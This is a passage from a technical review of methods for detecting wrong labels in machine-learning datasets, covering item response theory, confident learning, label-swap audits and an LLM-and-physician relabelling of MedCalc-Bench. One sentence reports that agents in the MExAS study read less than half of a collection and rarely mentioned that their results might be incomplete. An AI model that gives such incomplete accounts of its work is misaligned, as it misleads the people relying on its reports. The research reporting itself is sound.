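| Anthropic red-team (accuracy) | 12.4% | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| Anthropic harmlessness (accuracy) | 15.1% | 48.0 | 63.2 |

The gains are small except for Anthropic's harmlessness data, where Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor labels mainly to their own conversion of the data. They split each pair of conversations and labelled the preferred one "harmless" and the other "harmful", even if both were harmful. They also cut the red-team conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the whole conversation's label, which probably explains why an assistant's offer to help with an unspecified plan was labelled harmful. So many of the errors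 in these two rows may not be in the original datasets.

A human check on Civil Comments is less encouraging than the table. In-house annotators reviewed 1,000 comments with flagged toxicity labels and 1,000 with unflagged ones. They judged 415 of the flagged labels wrong and 189 of the others. Zhu and colleagues report that the method found 69% of the errors (415 of 604), but the two groups are far from equal in size. Weighting them by their shares of the dataset gives an error rate of

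$$0.048 \times 0.415 + 0.952 \times 0.189 \approx 0.20$$

By this estimate, the method finds only about a tenth of the errors. Changing all 1,000 flagged labels would have corrected 415 and made 585 correct ones wrong. Some of the disagreement comes from different thresholds for calling a comment toxic, since a comment here counted as toxic if about 30% of the original raters called it toxic. Still, given these results, it seems better to use the method to choose labels for human review than to change them automatically.

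BERT's F1 on these reviewed comments nevertheless rose from 47.3 to 53.9 after training on the changed labels. F1 does not count harmless comments that the model labels correctly. Most of the changes were from "non-toxic" to "toxic", so F1 could rise if the model caught more toxic comments, even if it also wrongly flagged more harmless ones.

Comparing the labels of neighbouring texts works best for scattered errors. If a whole group of similar texts was mislabelled through one template, their labels match and the method flags none of them.

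Detailed safety labels need a separate check from the overall "safe" or "unsafe" label. *ATBench* (2026) is a test set of 1,000 recorded runs by AI agents. Automatic filters removed many wrong "safe" and "unsafe" labels, and five of the paper's authors then reviewed every run before release. Among the runs that remained "unsafe", they made 165 corrections to the labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. A model trained on labels with such errors could recognise a dangerous run and still learn the wrong reason for the danger.

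### Finding wrong labels from many models' answers

If strong models choose the labelled answer less often than weak ones do, the label may be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this idea on seven tests with 20,986 items, most of them preference pairs. Item response theory was developed to analyse exams for people. It estimates the ability of each test taker and the properties of each question together. Land and Bikel used 114 models as test takers and modelled the chance that a model picks the labelled answer as

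$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the item and a how sharply the item separates weak from strong models. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The chance therefore moves from c for very weak models to d for very strong ones. For a hard question with a correct label, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged it if 0 fitted the answers better.

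This method flagged 874 of the 19,164 items left after removing those with tied or identical answers. GPT-5.4 then judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, leaving out matters of taste, it judged 95% mislabelled. But GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the other strong models. The method also flagged six expert-written science questions that Land and Bikel treated as correct, probably because strong models had all given the same plausible wrong answer. Experts should therefore review flagged items before anyone changes them.

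The share of flagged items depends heavily on how the labels were made:

| Test items | Source of the label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard chat | A short reply is "better" than a detailed one with planted errors | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | A program checks whether a reply obeys a constraint | 21% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | The answer key of an older test, MMLU-Pro | 14% |
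| RM-Bench, hard maths | A match with the stored final answer | 3% |
| GSM-MC, school maths | The final answer from the original dataset | Less than 1% |

Land and Bikel read the flagged items and found that the most common problem was a label that is correct only by the rule used to construct it. RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect errors in well-presented replies. It pairs a GPT-4o reply with a copy containing planted factual errors, and labels the original as better. Both replies also come in different styles, and the hard items pair a short version of the original with a detailed version of the faulty copy.

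The short version can leave out most of what the user wanted. One user asked for a sorting algorithm in the programming language Lean 4, with an explanation of the code, and the short "better" reply was a single sentence naming the algorithm's steps, with no code. A detailed reply with working code and one false remark would help the user more, but the rule would still label it worse. People had checked these items, but confirming that the longer reply contains an error does not show that the shorter one is better.

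Other items have no single defensible label. One pairs two correct solutions to a geometry problem, one written as a short paragraph and the other as numbered steps. Land and Bikel point out that such pairs may do little harm in training, where the noise can average out over many examples. In a test, however, each pair counts for or against a model.

The remaining errors came from older datasets. Makers of new tests had copied mistaken preferences, and wrong answers from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without rechecking them. Copying can also multiply an error, as in RM-Bench, which has nine versions of a pair in which someone asks how to beat his wife at checkers and both replies refuse to help with domestic violence.

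Correcting the original dataset does not correct the copies. Anyone who reuses labels should therefore record the version of the source dataset and keep the original example numbers, so that they can apply later corrections. If the source is unknown, an auditor can search older datasets for distinctive questions and read those datasets' published lists of errors.

A model's agreement with wrong labels may also reveal where its training data came from. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model that scores highly on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the suspected wrong preference labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Its training data may have included some of the test items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the test. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data is not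 public.

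## Ranking suspect examples by how a model fits them

Land and Bikel needed answers from 114 models. Most auditors have only one model and the dataset it trains on, but they can still learn a lot from how easily the model fits each label. The model tends to assign a low probability to a label that contradicts the rest of the data, or to take longer to learn it. Several methods rank labels by these signs so that experts can check the most suspicious ones first. All of them use the labels under audit as the standard for what is normal, which works well for scattered errors but badly for systematic ones.

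### Out-of-sample loss

The simplest score is the loss on a single label:

$$L(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

A label that the model considers 90% likely has a loss of 0.11, and one that it considers 1% likely has a loss of 4.6. The model must not have trained on the example, because it may have memorised the label. To score a whole training set, the auditor uses cross-validation:

1. Split the dataset into parts, for example five.
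2. Fine-tune a model on four parts and compute the loss on each label in the fifth.
3. Repeat until every label has a loss, then sort the labels from highest to lowest.

Most of the computation goes into five rounds of fine-tuning. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) tested this ranking on film reviews, product reviews and legal documents. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is large when wrong labels are concentrated at the top of the list, was 9 to 36 percentage points higher than for earlier detectors. In a comparison of many models, those with a lower loss on the task also detected errors more precisely, so it makes sense to use a strong model.

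A high loss doesn't prove that a label is wrong. A correct diagnosis of a rare disease may have as high a loss as a wrong diagnosis of a common one, so an expert still has to decide whether the label is correct.

### Confident learning

A loss ranking doesn't say where to stop, and it treats all classes alike even though a model may be much surer about some than others. *Confident Learning* (2019) addresses both problems. It starts from the same out-of-sample probabilities and sets a threshold for each class j:

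$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} p(j \mid x)$$

Here n_j is the number of examples labelled j, so the threshold is the average probability that the model gives to class j on those examples. If an example has a different label but its probability for class j reaches the threshold, the method treats it as a probable j. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method picks the most probable one. These cases form the list of suspects, and counting them gives an estimate of the error rate.

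With thresholds of 60% for "pneumonia" and 90% for "normal", a report labelled "normal" is suspect if the model gives it a 65% chance of pneumonia. A 70% chance of being normal is not enough to make a report labelled "pneumonia" suspect, because the model's confidence is usually much higher for normal reports.

*Confident Learning* proves that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if three conditions hold. The errors must depend only on the true class. Each label must be more common among examples of its own class than among examples of any other class. The model's probabilities must also be accurate enough to keep examples on the right side of the thresholds. A faulty template breaks the first condition because its errors depend on the input.

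The default thresholds can be too cautious. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), confident learning found 42.3% of the mislabelled images in a pneumonia dataset, while a new method found 84.7% with similar precision. The two methods often ranked images about equally well, so much of the difference came from their thresholds for flagging an image. An auditor with time left after checking the flagged labels should therefore continue down the ranking.

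The measured precision also depends on who checks the flags. Northcutt and colleagues had crowd workers check 1,310 film reviews that confident learning had flagged, and the workers rejected 725 of the labels. When Chong and colleagues repeated the check with safeguards against careless work, workers rejected only 541 labels, and agreement between them rose sharply.

### Scores recorded during training

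Other methods track how well a model fits each label during training, on the assumption that it first learns what most examples have in common and only later memorises the exceptions.

The area under the margin compares the probability of the recorded label with that of its strongest rival. As *LEMoN* (2024) describes it, the score is the average over E epochs, or passes through the data:

$$\text{AUM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left[p_e(y \mid x) - \max_{c \neq y} p_e(c \mid x)\right]$$

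A label that the model fails to fit for most of the run gets a low or negative score. Dataset maps, a related method, record the mean and spread of the probability the model assigns to the given label across epochs. A low mean marks the example as hard to learn and possibly mislabelled. Both methods need only one training run, but they require saving the probabilities during that run.

TracIn uses gradients, the lists of changes to the model's parameters that would reduce the loss on an example. It estimates how much training on one example affects the loss on another. Applied to a single example, it gives the self-influence, added up over saved copies of the model called checkpoints:

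$$\text{self-influence}(z) = \sum_{t} \eta_t \,\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_t, z) \rVert^2$$

where z is the example with its label, θ_t the parameters at checkpoint t and η_t the learning rate. A large value means that the model had to change a lot to fit this one example, as it might for a wrong label. TracIn needs the checkpoints and a gradient for every example at each of them.

### The label-swap audit

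An auditor who receives a finished model may have no checkpoints and no way to retrain it. By then the model may have memorised its wrong labels, so their loss is low and their gradients are small. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, developed a method for this situation. It ignores the size of each gradient and looks at its pattern:

1. Compute the gradient g(y) for an example under its recorded label y, using only certain parameters in the last four blocks of the network. Drop the signs and divide by the total, which gives the gradient allocation:

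$$q(y) = \frac{|g(y)|}{\lVert g(y) \rVert_1}$$

2. Average the allocations of all examples with the same label to get a typical pattern μ for each class. (An example does not count towards the average for its own class when the method compares the two.)
3. Measure how much better the example's allocation matches its own class than any other:

$$m(y) = \cos\big(q(y), \mu_y\big) - \max_{c \neq y}\cos\big(q(y), \mu_c\big)$$

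4. Find the closest other class, a. Relabel the example as a, recompute its allocation, and flag the example if m(a) is greater than m(y).

For example, a gradient of (−2, 6, 0, 2) gives the allocation (0.2, 0.6, 0, 0.2). If the gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, the allocation stays the same.

This matters because memorising a label mainly shrinks its gradient. Li and colleagues show that

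$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(y) = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_\theta\, \varphi$$

where p_y is the probability of the recorded label, and φ is the model's raw score for that label minus a weighted average of the scores for the other classes. As p_y rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the factor 1 − p_y falls from 0.5 to 0.001. It cancels out when the method divides by the total.

The remaining pattern depends on both the input and the label. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" activates the network like a cat but produces the error signal of a dog, so its allocation matches neither class well. Relabelling it as a cat makes the activations and the error signal agree. The formula doesn't guarantee that the pattern lasts, because training also changes the rest of the network, so this has to be tested.

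Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs labelled by crowd workers. In the noisiest version, about 40% of the labels are wrong. They trained two image models until they had memorised at least 99% of the wrong labels. They then measured the AUC, here the chance that a random wrong label looks more suspicious than a random correct one. The margin in step 3 scored 0.94 to 0.96, against 0.73 to 0.76 for the loss, the size of the gradient and the self-influence. The full test did about as well as the margin:

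| Score | What the auditor needs | AUC, ViT-S | AUC, ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Final model | 0.757 | 0.741 |
| Self-influence | Final model | 0.747 | 0.733 |
| Label swap | Final model | 0.965 | 0.954 |
| TracIn | Five checkpoints | 0.934 | 0.948 |
| Confident learning | Four more training runs | 0.967 | Not reported |
| Loss after two epochs | An early checkpoint | 0.980 | 0.981 |

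The last row suggests an easier option for anyone who controls the training, which is to rank examples by their plain loss very early in training. This beat the label-swap audit of the finished model. The audit is most useful when only the finished model is available. It is also fast, taking 14 seconds to check 5,000 images for ViT-S, while confident learning needed about 23 minutes for its extra training runs.

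The share of flagged examples gives a conservative estimate of the error rate. For ViT-S on the noisiest labels, 39.4% of which were wrong, the audit found about 72% of the errors, and 97% of its flags were correct. It therefore flagged about 29% of the examples (39.4% × 0.72/0.97). On clean data it flagged at most 1%.

The audit also works when the data cannot leave a hospital or company. The owner can compute the gradients and send the auditor a few numbers per example, 24 for a dataset with ten classes. Li and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the images from these numbers, but its reconstructions were no better than the average image of each class.

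#### Results on text

The results for language models are much weaker. Li and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and text classification task, some with human errors and some with simulated ones. In all nine, the label-swap audit had the highest AUC of the methods that use only the final model, but it averaged 0.723, against 0.53 to 0.58 for the others. TracIn, which uses more than the final model, averaged 0.760.

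The audit found even fewer of the errors in the training data of Qwen3-1.7B, the only model of the kind used in chatbots. This model was trained on news articles, 37.4% of which had wrong human labels. The audit had an AUC of 0.775 but flagged only about 6% of the examples and found about one error in seven. Most of the flagged examples were mislabeled, so flags are worth reviewing, but a low number of them is not evidence that the data is clean.

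#### Retraining without the flagged examples

Li and colleagues also removed the flagged examples and retrained the image models. Test accuracy rose in all 22 settings with wrong labels, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points. The largest gains, up to 47 points, came when about 60% of the labels had simulated errors. For ViT-S on a cleaner version of CIFAR-10N, where human errors affected about 9% of the labels, accuracy rose from 94.6% to 96.3%.

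Confident learning did about as well as the label-swap audit. Across the 11 ViT-S settings, average accuracy was 90.3% after removing the examples that confident learning flagged, 90.2% after removing those that the label-swap audit flagged, and 85.8% after removing those with the highest final loss. Li and colleagues did not run this experiment on text.

### When most labels of one kind are wrong

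All of these methods can rank correct labels as more suspect than wrong ones. Suppose a template produced 100 examples, and a fault gave 90 of them the same kind of wrong answer. An expert corrected the other ten by hand, and nothing in the inputs distinguishes the two groups. In cross-validation, a model that trains on most of these examples learns the faulty rule. It gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.88 and the correct one about 0.10.

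The 90 wrong labels then have a loss of 0.13, while the ten correct ones have a loss of about 2.3 and go to the top of the list. If the auditor replaces those ten labels with the model's preferred answers, all 100 labels will be wrong.

These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. They assume that the model keeps 2% of its probability for other answers and divides the rest in proportion to the labels it has seen. The same assumption gives the losses for other error rates:

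| Share of the template's labels with the error | Loss on a wrong label | Loss on a correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.13 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 2.3 |

What matters is the error rate among examples that look alike to the model, not the rate in the whole dataset.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports the closest real test. The researchers and seven student volunteers checked all 400,000 scanned pages in a dataset with 16 categories, and found an error or unresolved doubt in 11.8% of the test labels. Eleven models were then trained on the uncorrected training labels, and confident learning used their predictions to audit the test set. It estimated an error rate of only 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model, and found 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels.

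The most accurate model found the fewest label errors. Many of the errors follow a pattern. For example, 84% of the pages that reviewers moved out of the "letter" category were memos. The same mistakes occur in the training and test sets, so a model that learns the training labels well also predicts the wrong test labels.

The ranking was still useful. Reviewers who checked the most suspicious 11.8% of pages would have found errors in 34.5% to 40.0% of the labels, about three times the rate in a random sample.

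Li and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, compare scattered and consistent errors more directly. In one experiment, they replaced labels with random ones until about 60% were wrong. In another, they changed 40% of the labels in each class to one fixed, related class:

| Method (AUC, ViT-S) | 60% wrong, random classes | 40% wrong, one related class |
|---|---|---|
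| Label swap | 0.993 | 0.935 |
| Confident learning | 0.967 | 0.691 |
| TracIn | 0.918 | 0.709 |
| Loss, final model | 0.867 | 0.590 |

Every method did worse on the consistent errors, even though there were fewer of them. The label-swap audit held up best, but on a dataset of 1,000 species, it found 97% of the labels that had been changed to a random species and only 49% of those changed to a related one. The pattern was similar for human mistakes in CIFAR-100N, where the audit found 54% of the labels that named an unrelated kind of object but 28% of those where annotators had confused similar classes, such as two kinds of tree.

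The consistent errors in these experiments also involved similar classes, so the experiments did not separate the effect of consistency from that of class similarity. They also left 60% of the labels in each class correct, so they did not test the case where most labels of one kind are wrong. The label-swap audit would probably fail in that case too, because it would calculate the typical pattern for a class largely from wrong labels.

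### Real errors are harder to find than simulated ones

Researchers often test detectors on randomly planted errors, which makes the detectors look better than they are. Chong and colleagues compared random errors with human errors, which were annotators' labels that disagreed with the final answer. In one version, they took all the dissenting labels from a single annotator, which preserves that person's habits. The random errors had distinctively high losses, while the losses on human errors overlapped much more with those on correct labels.

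Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, made a similar comparison for the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles. They collected six sets of faulty labels for the same 5,885 sentences. For each set, they also simulated errors at a similar rate, with the same frequency of confusion between classes. They trained a model on each version and tested it on clean labels, where a model trained on clean data scored 94.0:

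| Source of the labels | Error rate | F1 after real errors | F1 after simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Crowd workers, best available answer | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| Matches with a knowledge base | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 |
| Rules and other models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 |

The experts' mistakes lowered the score by about four points, while a similar number of simulated mistakes barely changed it. Simulated mistakes lowered the score more than real ones only when the labels came from rules and other models.

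Methods that track how a model fits each example during training assume that it learns correct labels before it memorises wrong ones. Merdjanovska and colleagues also examined this assumption. With simulated errors, the model's predictions at first matched the clean labels more often than the faulty ones it was training on, and it memorised the errors later. With real errors, its predictions matched the faulty labels more often from the start, so there may be no early period in which wrong labels stand out.

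Filtering the data with confident learning gave an average score of 77.0, slightly below the 77.2 without filtering. Removing every sentence that contained an error would have given 86.0, so filtering would have helped if the method had found the right sentences. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports a similar gap for images, where all the methods it tested struggled with real errors. An auditor should therefore be sceptical of a detector whose published results come only from planted errors.

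### Holding out whole templates

*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) points out that both confident learning and the area under the margin train a model on the faulty dataset itself. The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing what the model gets to see. In ordinary cross-validation, examples from the same template end up in both the training part and the part under audit. It is better to keep them together:

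1. Use the record of the labelling pipeline to note the template, source document, annotator and script behind each label.
2. Choose one of these, such as the template, and put all examples that share it in the same part.
3. Score each label with a model that has not trained on that part.
4. Repeat with another grouping if the pipeline suggests a different kind of fault.

In the illustration, a model that has never seen the faulty template has to rely on other templates and on what it learned in pretraining. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and the faulty one 0.1, the 90 wrong labels each have a loss of 2.3 and the ten correct ones 0.36, so the wrong labels now rank as more suspect.

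The held-out groups have to match the source of the error. In emrQA, the software cut answers badly across all 80 Medication templates, so a model trained without one template would still learn the error from the other 79. Holding out all the notes with broken lines would work better. If one annotator misunderstood the guidelines, the auditor should hold out that person's labels.

A template may also have a high loss simply because it is unfamiliar to the model, so a high average loss for a whole group is a reason to check a few of its labels, not to delete them. If every template shares the fault, there are no clean examples to train on, and the auditor needs an independent source for the answers, such as an expert or another language model.

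It also helps to count the flags from each pipeline step before reviewing individual labels. One template with 60 flags out of 100 is more informative than 60 flags spread over the whole dataset. Land and Bikel's flags, for example, were concentrated where certain rules had produced the labels. But a template with no flags can still be entirely wrong, so the auditor should also check a few labels from groups without flags.

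Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured the benefit of grouping on the Super-NaturalInstructions part of *DONKII*. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 100% if every faulty item ranks above every correct one. Ranking individual examples achieved at best 48.1%, while ranking whole tasks achieved 69.3%. Scoring a task by the median of its examples' scores generally worked better than using the mean.

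Part of this improvement probably comes from the test itself. A random ranking of individual examples would score 34.9%. The test on tasks seems to have compared 17 faulty tasks with 17 corrected ones, so a random ranking would score around 50%. The gain over chance would then be about 19 points for tasks and 13 for individual examples, a smaller gap than the one between the raw scores.

### Choosing a score for written replies

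A written reply has a probability for every token, and the auditor has to combine them into one score. Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared four ways of doing this, each averaged over the epochs of training:

- the average probability of the tokens;
- perplexity, which rises with the average loss per token;
- the probability of the least likely token;
- the average margin between each token and its strongest rival.

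For individual examples, the average probability worked best. Written out, it is

$$\bar P = \frac{1}{E\,|y|}\sum_{e}\sum_{t} p_e(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the reply y, and the sum adds up the probability of every token in each of the E epochs. Low values are suspicious. The table gives the average precision of each score, using the model size at which the average probability did best:

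| Dataset | Random order | Average probability | Perplexity | Least likely token | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 (planted errors) | 50.0 | 84.3 | 73.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 34.9 | 48.1 | 33.4 | 34.5 | 34.1 |
| Alpaca | 45.1 | 55.4 | 54.5 | 50.3 | 47.9 |

Ranking by average probability beat random order by 34 points on planted errors but by only 10 to 13 on real ones. Perplexity did best for ranking whole tasks. Larger models were not consistently better, and the largest scored lowest on average across the three datasets when ranking by average probability.

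These results are only a rough guide for current models. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used the T5 family, which is several years old. The stored replies were also short, averaging 6 to 9 words in the first two datasets and 44 in Alpaca. In a reply of 400 tokens, even if the probability of a single wrong digit falls from 0.9 to zero, the average token probability falls by only about 0.002. The least likely token might be the wrong digit, but it might also be an unusual name.

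For long replies, it is probably better to score the final answer, or each factual claim, separately from the surrounding text. The auditor can then compare final answers from the same template without penalising a reply for its style.

Current models may also have seen popular datasets during pretraining. A model can then assign a wrong label high probability because it memorized the label, even if the auditor left that example out of fine-tuning. The auditor can check for this by rewording some of the inputs, changing their numbers and recomputing the correct answers. If the model still assigns higher probability to the original answers, its low loss on the original examples is weak evidence that their labels are correct.

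## Recomputing labels with language models and physicians

If a script got most labels of one kind wrong, the auditor needs answers that don't come from the dataset. Physicians can supply them, but slowly, so a language model can first recompute every label from the original input. Physicians can then concentrate on the cases where its answer differs from the dataset's label. Ye and colleagues used this approach on MedCalc-Bench and also measured how the wrong labels affected a model trained on them.

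### How MedCalc-Bench got its labels

Each example in MedCalc-Bench pairs a patient note, usually from a published case report, with a question that asks for one of 55 clinical scores or measurements. There are 10,053 training examples and 1,047 test examples. The labelling pipeline had three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 matched notes with suitable calculators.
2. GPT-4 extracted the values that the calculator needs, such as the patient's age or a blood result.
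3. A Python script, one for each calculator, turned the values into an answer.

Despite the manual review that Khandekar and colleagues describe, Ye and colleagues found errors from all three steps.

A bad match produced the unanswerable question about sodium corrected for high blood sugar, since the patient's blood sugar was only 33 mg/dL. The label is what the usual formula gives if one applies it anyway:

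$$141 + 0.024 \times (33 - 100) = 139.392$$

This is a perfectly ordinary sodium level, so a check for implausible values would not catch it.

In another case, GPT-4 extracted the wrong value. The question asked for a patient's anion gap, a blood measurement that helps to explain excess acid, corrected for the protein albumin. The note does not give an albumin level. GPT-4 used the haemoglobin level of 17.1 g/dL instead, which is impossible for albumin. The uncorrected gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, and the usual correction adds 2.5 for each g/dL of albumin below 4:

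$$30 + 2.5 \times (4 - 17.1) = -2.75$$

The patient's blood was severely acidic, yet the label is a negative gap. The correct label is "unknown".

The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how conscious a patient is, counted one value twice, so its scores were too high. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* describes a similar fault in the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for long-term illnesses. The script looked for a field called "liver_diease", with an "s" missing, so no patient received any points for liver disease.

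### The three phases of the audit

Ye and colleagues first checked whether the labels were bad enough to justify more work. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with web search, each test example with its label, the extracted values and an explanation of the calculation, and told it to flag only serious problems. They ran this check five times on every example and counted an example as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. This identified 279 likely errors (26.6% of the test set) across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician picked seven flagged examples from his own field and agreed with the model on all seven, but he could see its criticism when he reviewed them.

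In the second phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the note and the question, because a model shown a label with a plausible explanation may accept it. It worked out the answer with web search and Python, and could also answer "unknown". A new label counted as firm if four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth was close. This gave firm labels for 887 test examples and left 160 undecided. The new label differed from the original by more than 5% in 220 cases and was "unknown" in another 66. These 286 disputed labels make up 27.3% of the test set, or 32% of the examples with a firm new label.

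Ye and colleagues take the similar results of the two phases, 26.6% and 27.3%, as a sanity check. This check is fairly weak, because both phases used the same model and similar totals can come from different examples.

Each run handled a single example. An agent given the whole dataset and asked to find all the wrong labels would probably miss many. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, asked agents to find every document that met some condition, such as containing a medical error, in collections of thousands. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5.5, reached an F1 of 64.4%. On samples of 100 documents, the agents scored between 92.9% and 94.0%. The samples were easier partly because half of their documents met the condition, compared with about 5% in the full collections. But some agents also read less than half of a collection, and they rarely mentioned that their results might be incomplete.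 A much weaker model found about as many of the matching documents as the best agent when a simple program made it classify every document.

In the final phase, three physician coauthors answered 50 of the disputed questions without seeing either label. Each question went to one physician, who could also answer "unknown". An answer counted as matching a label if the two were within 5%, or within one point for whole-number scores under 20. The physicians' answers matched the new label in 37 cases (74%) and the original in 10 (20%), so at least three matched neither.

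When a physician disagreed with the new label, Ye and colleagues read the model's reasoning. If they found that the model had consistently misapplied a scoring rule, they also corrected its labels on the same question for other patients.

Some of the disputed questions have no single right answer. Many notes cover weeks of a patient's care, and it is unclear from the question whether the score should describe the patient on admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Scoring rules also change. To compare opioids, doctors convert each dose to an equivalent amount of morphine. For daily methadone doses above 60 mg, older US guidance used a conversion factor of 12, and current guidance uses 4.7. For a patient taking 70 mg, the answer is 840 mg under the older guidance and 329 mg under the current guidance. Some states still publish the older factors.

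### Why the 50 cases do not give an error rate

The original labels failed to match the physicians in 40 of 50 cases, but this does not mean that 80% of MedCalc-Bench is wrong. All 50 came from the disputed labels, ranked by how far the two labels differed, with "unknown" counting as the largest possible difference. The physicians checked none of the other examples:

| Test examples | Number | Checked by a physician |
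|---|---|---|
| New label differs from the original or is "unknown" | 286 | 50 |
| New label agrees with the original | 601 | 0 |
| No firm new label | 160 | 0 |

If the 50 cases were typical of all 286 disputed labels, about 229 of the original labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test set, with a range of 18% to 24% from sampling error alone. The true number may be lower, because the sample seems to favour the largest disagreements. In one description of the study's method, the 50 cases were sampled from the ranked list, while in another they were the 50 largest differences. The rule for flagging a dispute was also stricter than the rule for matching a physician. For example, a score of 4 instead of 5 is a dispute under the 5% rule, but both scores would match a physician who answered 4.

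The claim that at least 27% of the labels are likely wrong therefore holds only if errors among the other 761 examples make up for any false flags. These examples probably do include some errors. The 160 undecided ones are hard cases, and Ye and colleagues reasonably expect many errors there. For the 601 on which the labels agree, GPT-4 and Gemini may sometimes have made the same mistake as the original label. But Ye and colleagues' estimate of the average size of the errors assumes that the two labels agree on all 761, even though 160 of these have no firm new label.

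Physicians could have checked a random sample from each of the three groups. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) took a step in this direction. Its main audit covered only the answers that a model had flagged, so an expert also checked 100 claims blind. This check made it possible to estimate what the model had missed, though the interval was wide, from 0.7% to 6.7%.

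Having one physician per case also makes it impossible to tell how often two physicians would have agreed. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which two oncologists each reviewed the same 80 reference answers to cancer treatment questions without seeing the other's verdict. They judged whether each answer was clinically correct and, separately, whether it appeared in the treatment guideline. But unlike the physicians in the MedCalc-Bench audit, they saw the reference answer while judging it.

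### When every run makes the same mistake

Taking a vote among several runs removes random slips. Suppose that each run has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least four of the five runs are wrong is

$$5 \times 0.2^4 \times 0.8 + 0.2^5 = 0.0067$$

or about 0.7%. Even this is too high, since the wrong runs would also have to give the same wrong answer. But suppose instead that the 20% comes from a scoring rule that the model always misreads. All five runs then make the same mistake on the same patients, and the vote removes nothing.

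Real errors are probably a mixture. In the table below, every run is wrong 20% of the time, but the share of examples that all runs misread in the same way varies. The remaining errors are independent, and the calculation counts any four wrong runs as agreeing:

| Examples that every run misreads | Firm but wrong labels | No firm label |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 17% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 9% |
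| 20% | 20% | 0% |

As more of the errors become shared, the runs agree more often, even though each run is wrong just as often.

If Gemini's five runs had made errors independently, each at a rate of 20%, the whole test set should contain about seven firm but wrong labels. The physicians disagreed with 13 labels in just 50 cases. These cases were unusually difficult, and some of the 13 disagreements may reflect ambiguous questions or the physicians' own mistakes. Even so, the five runs seem to have shared some misreadings, a risk that Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

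Using different models has limited benefit because they often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. With three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they picked at random. The models tested agreed much more often, and two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with several of today's stronger models would therefore reduce the number of errors but might not make the remaining ones independent.

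*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

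### Effects on test scores and training

Ye and colleagues scored four leading models of early 2026 against both sets of labels. On the 887 examples with firm new labels, the models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. Some of this gain may come from the models making the same errors as Gemini, but most of it is probably real, given how often the physicians agreed with the new labels.

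To test how the labels affect training, they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. The method, GRPO, makes an answer more likely if it earns more reward than the model's other attempts at the same question. Both copies were trained on the same 4,593 examples, in the same order and with the same settings. One received its main reward for matching the original labels, and the other for matching the new ones.

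| Test | Correct answers come from | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed cases | Physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 test examples | New labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| MedCalc-Bench v1.2 | Its own labels | 63.0% | 64.1% |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | Its own labels | 62.3% | 64.2% |
| MedQA, general medical questions | Its own labels | 78.2% | 79.2% |

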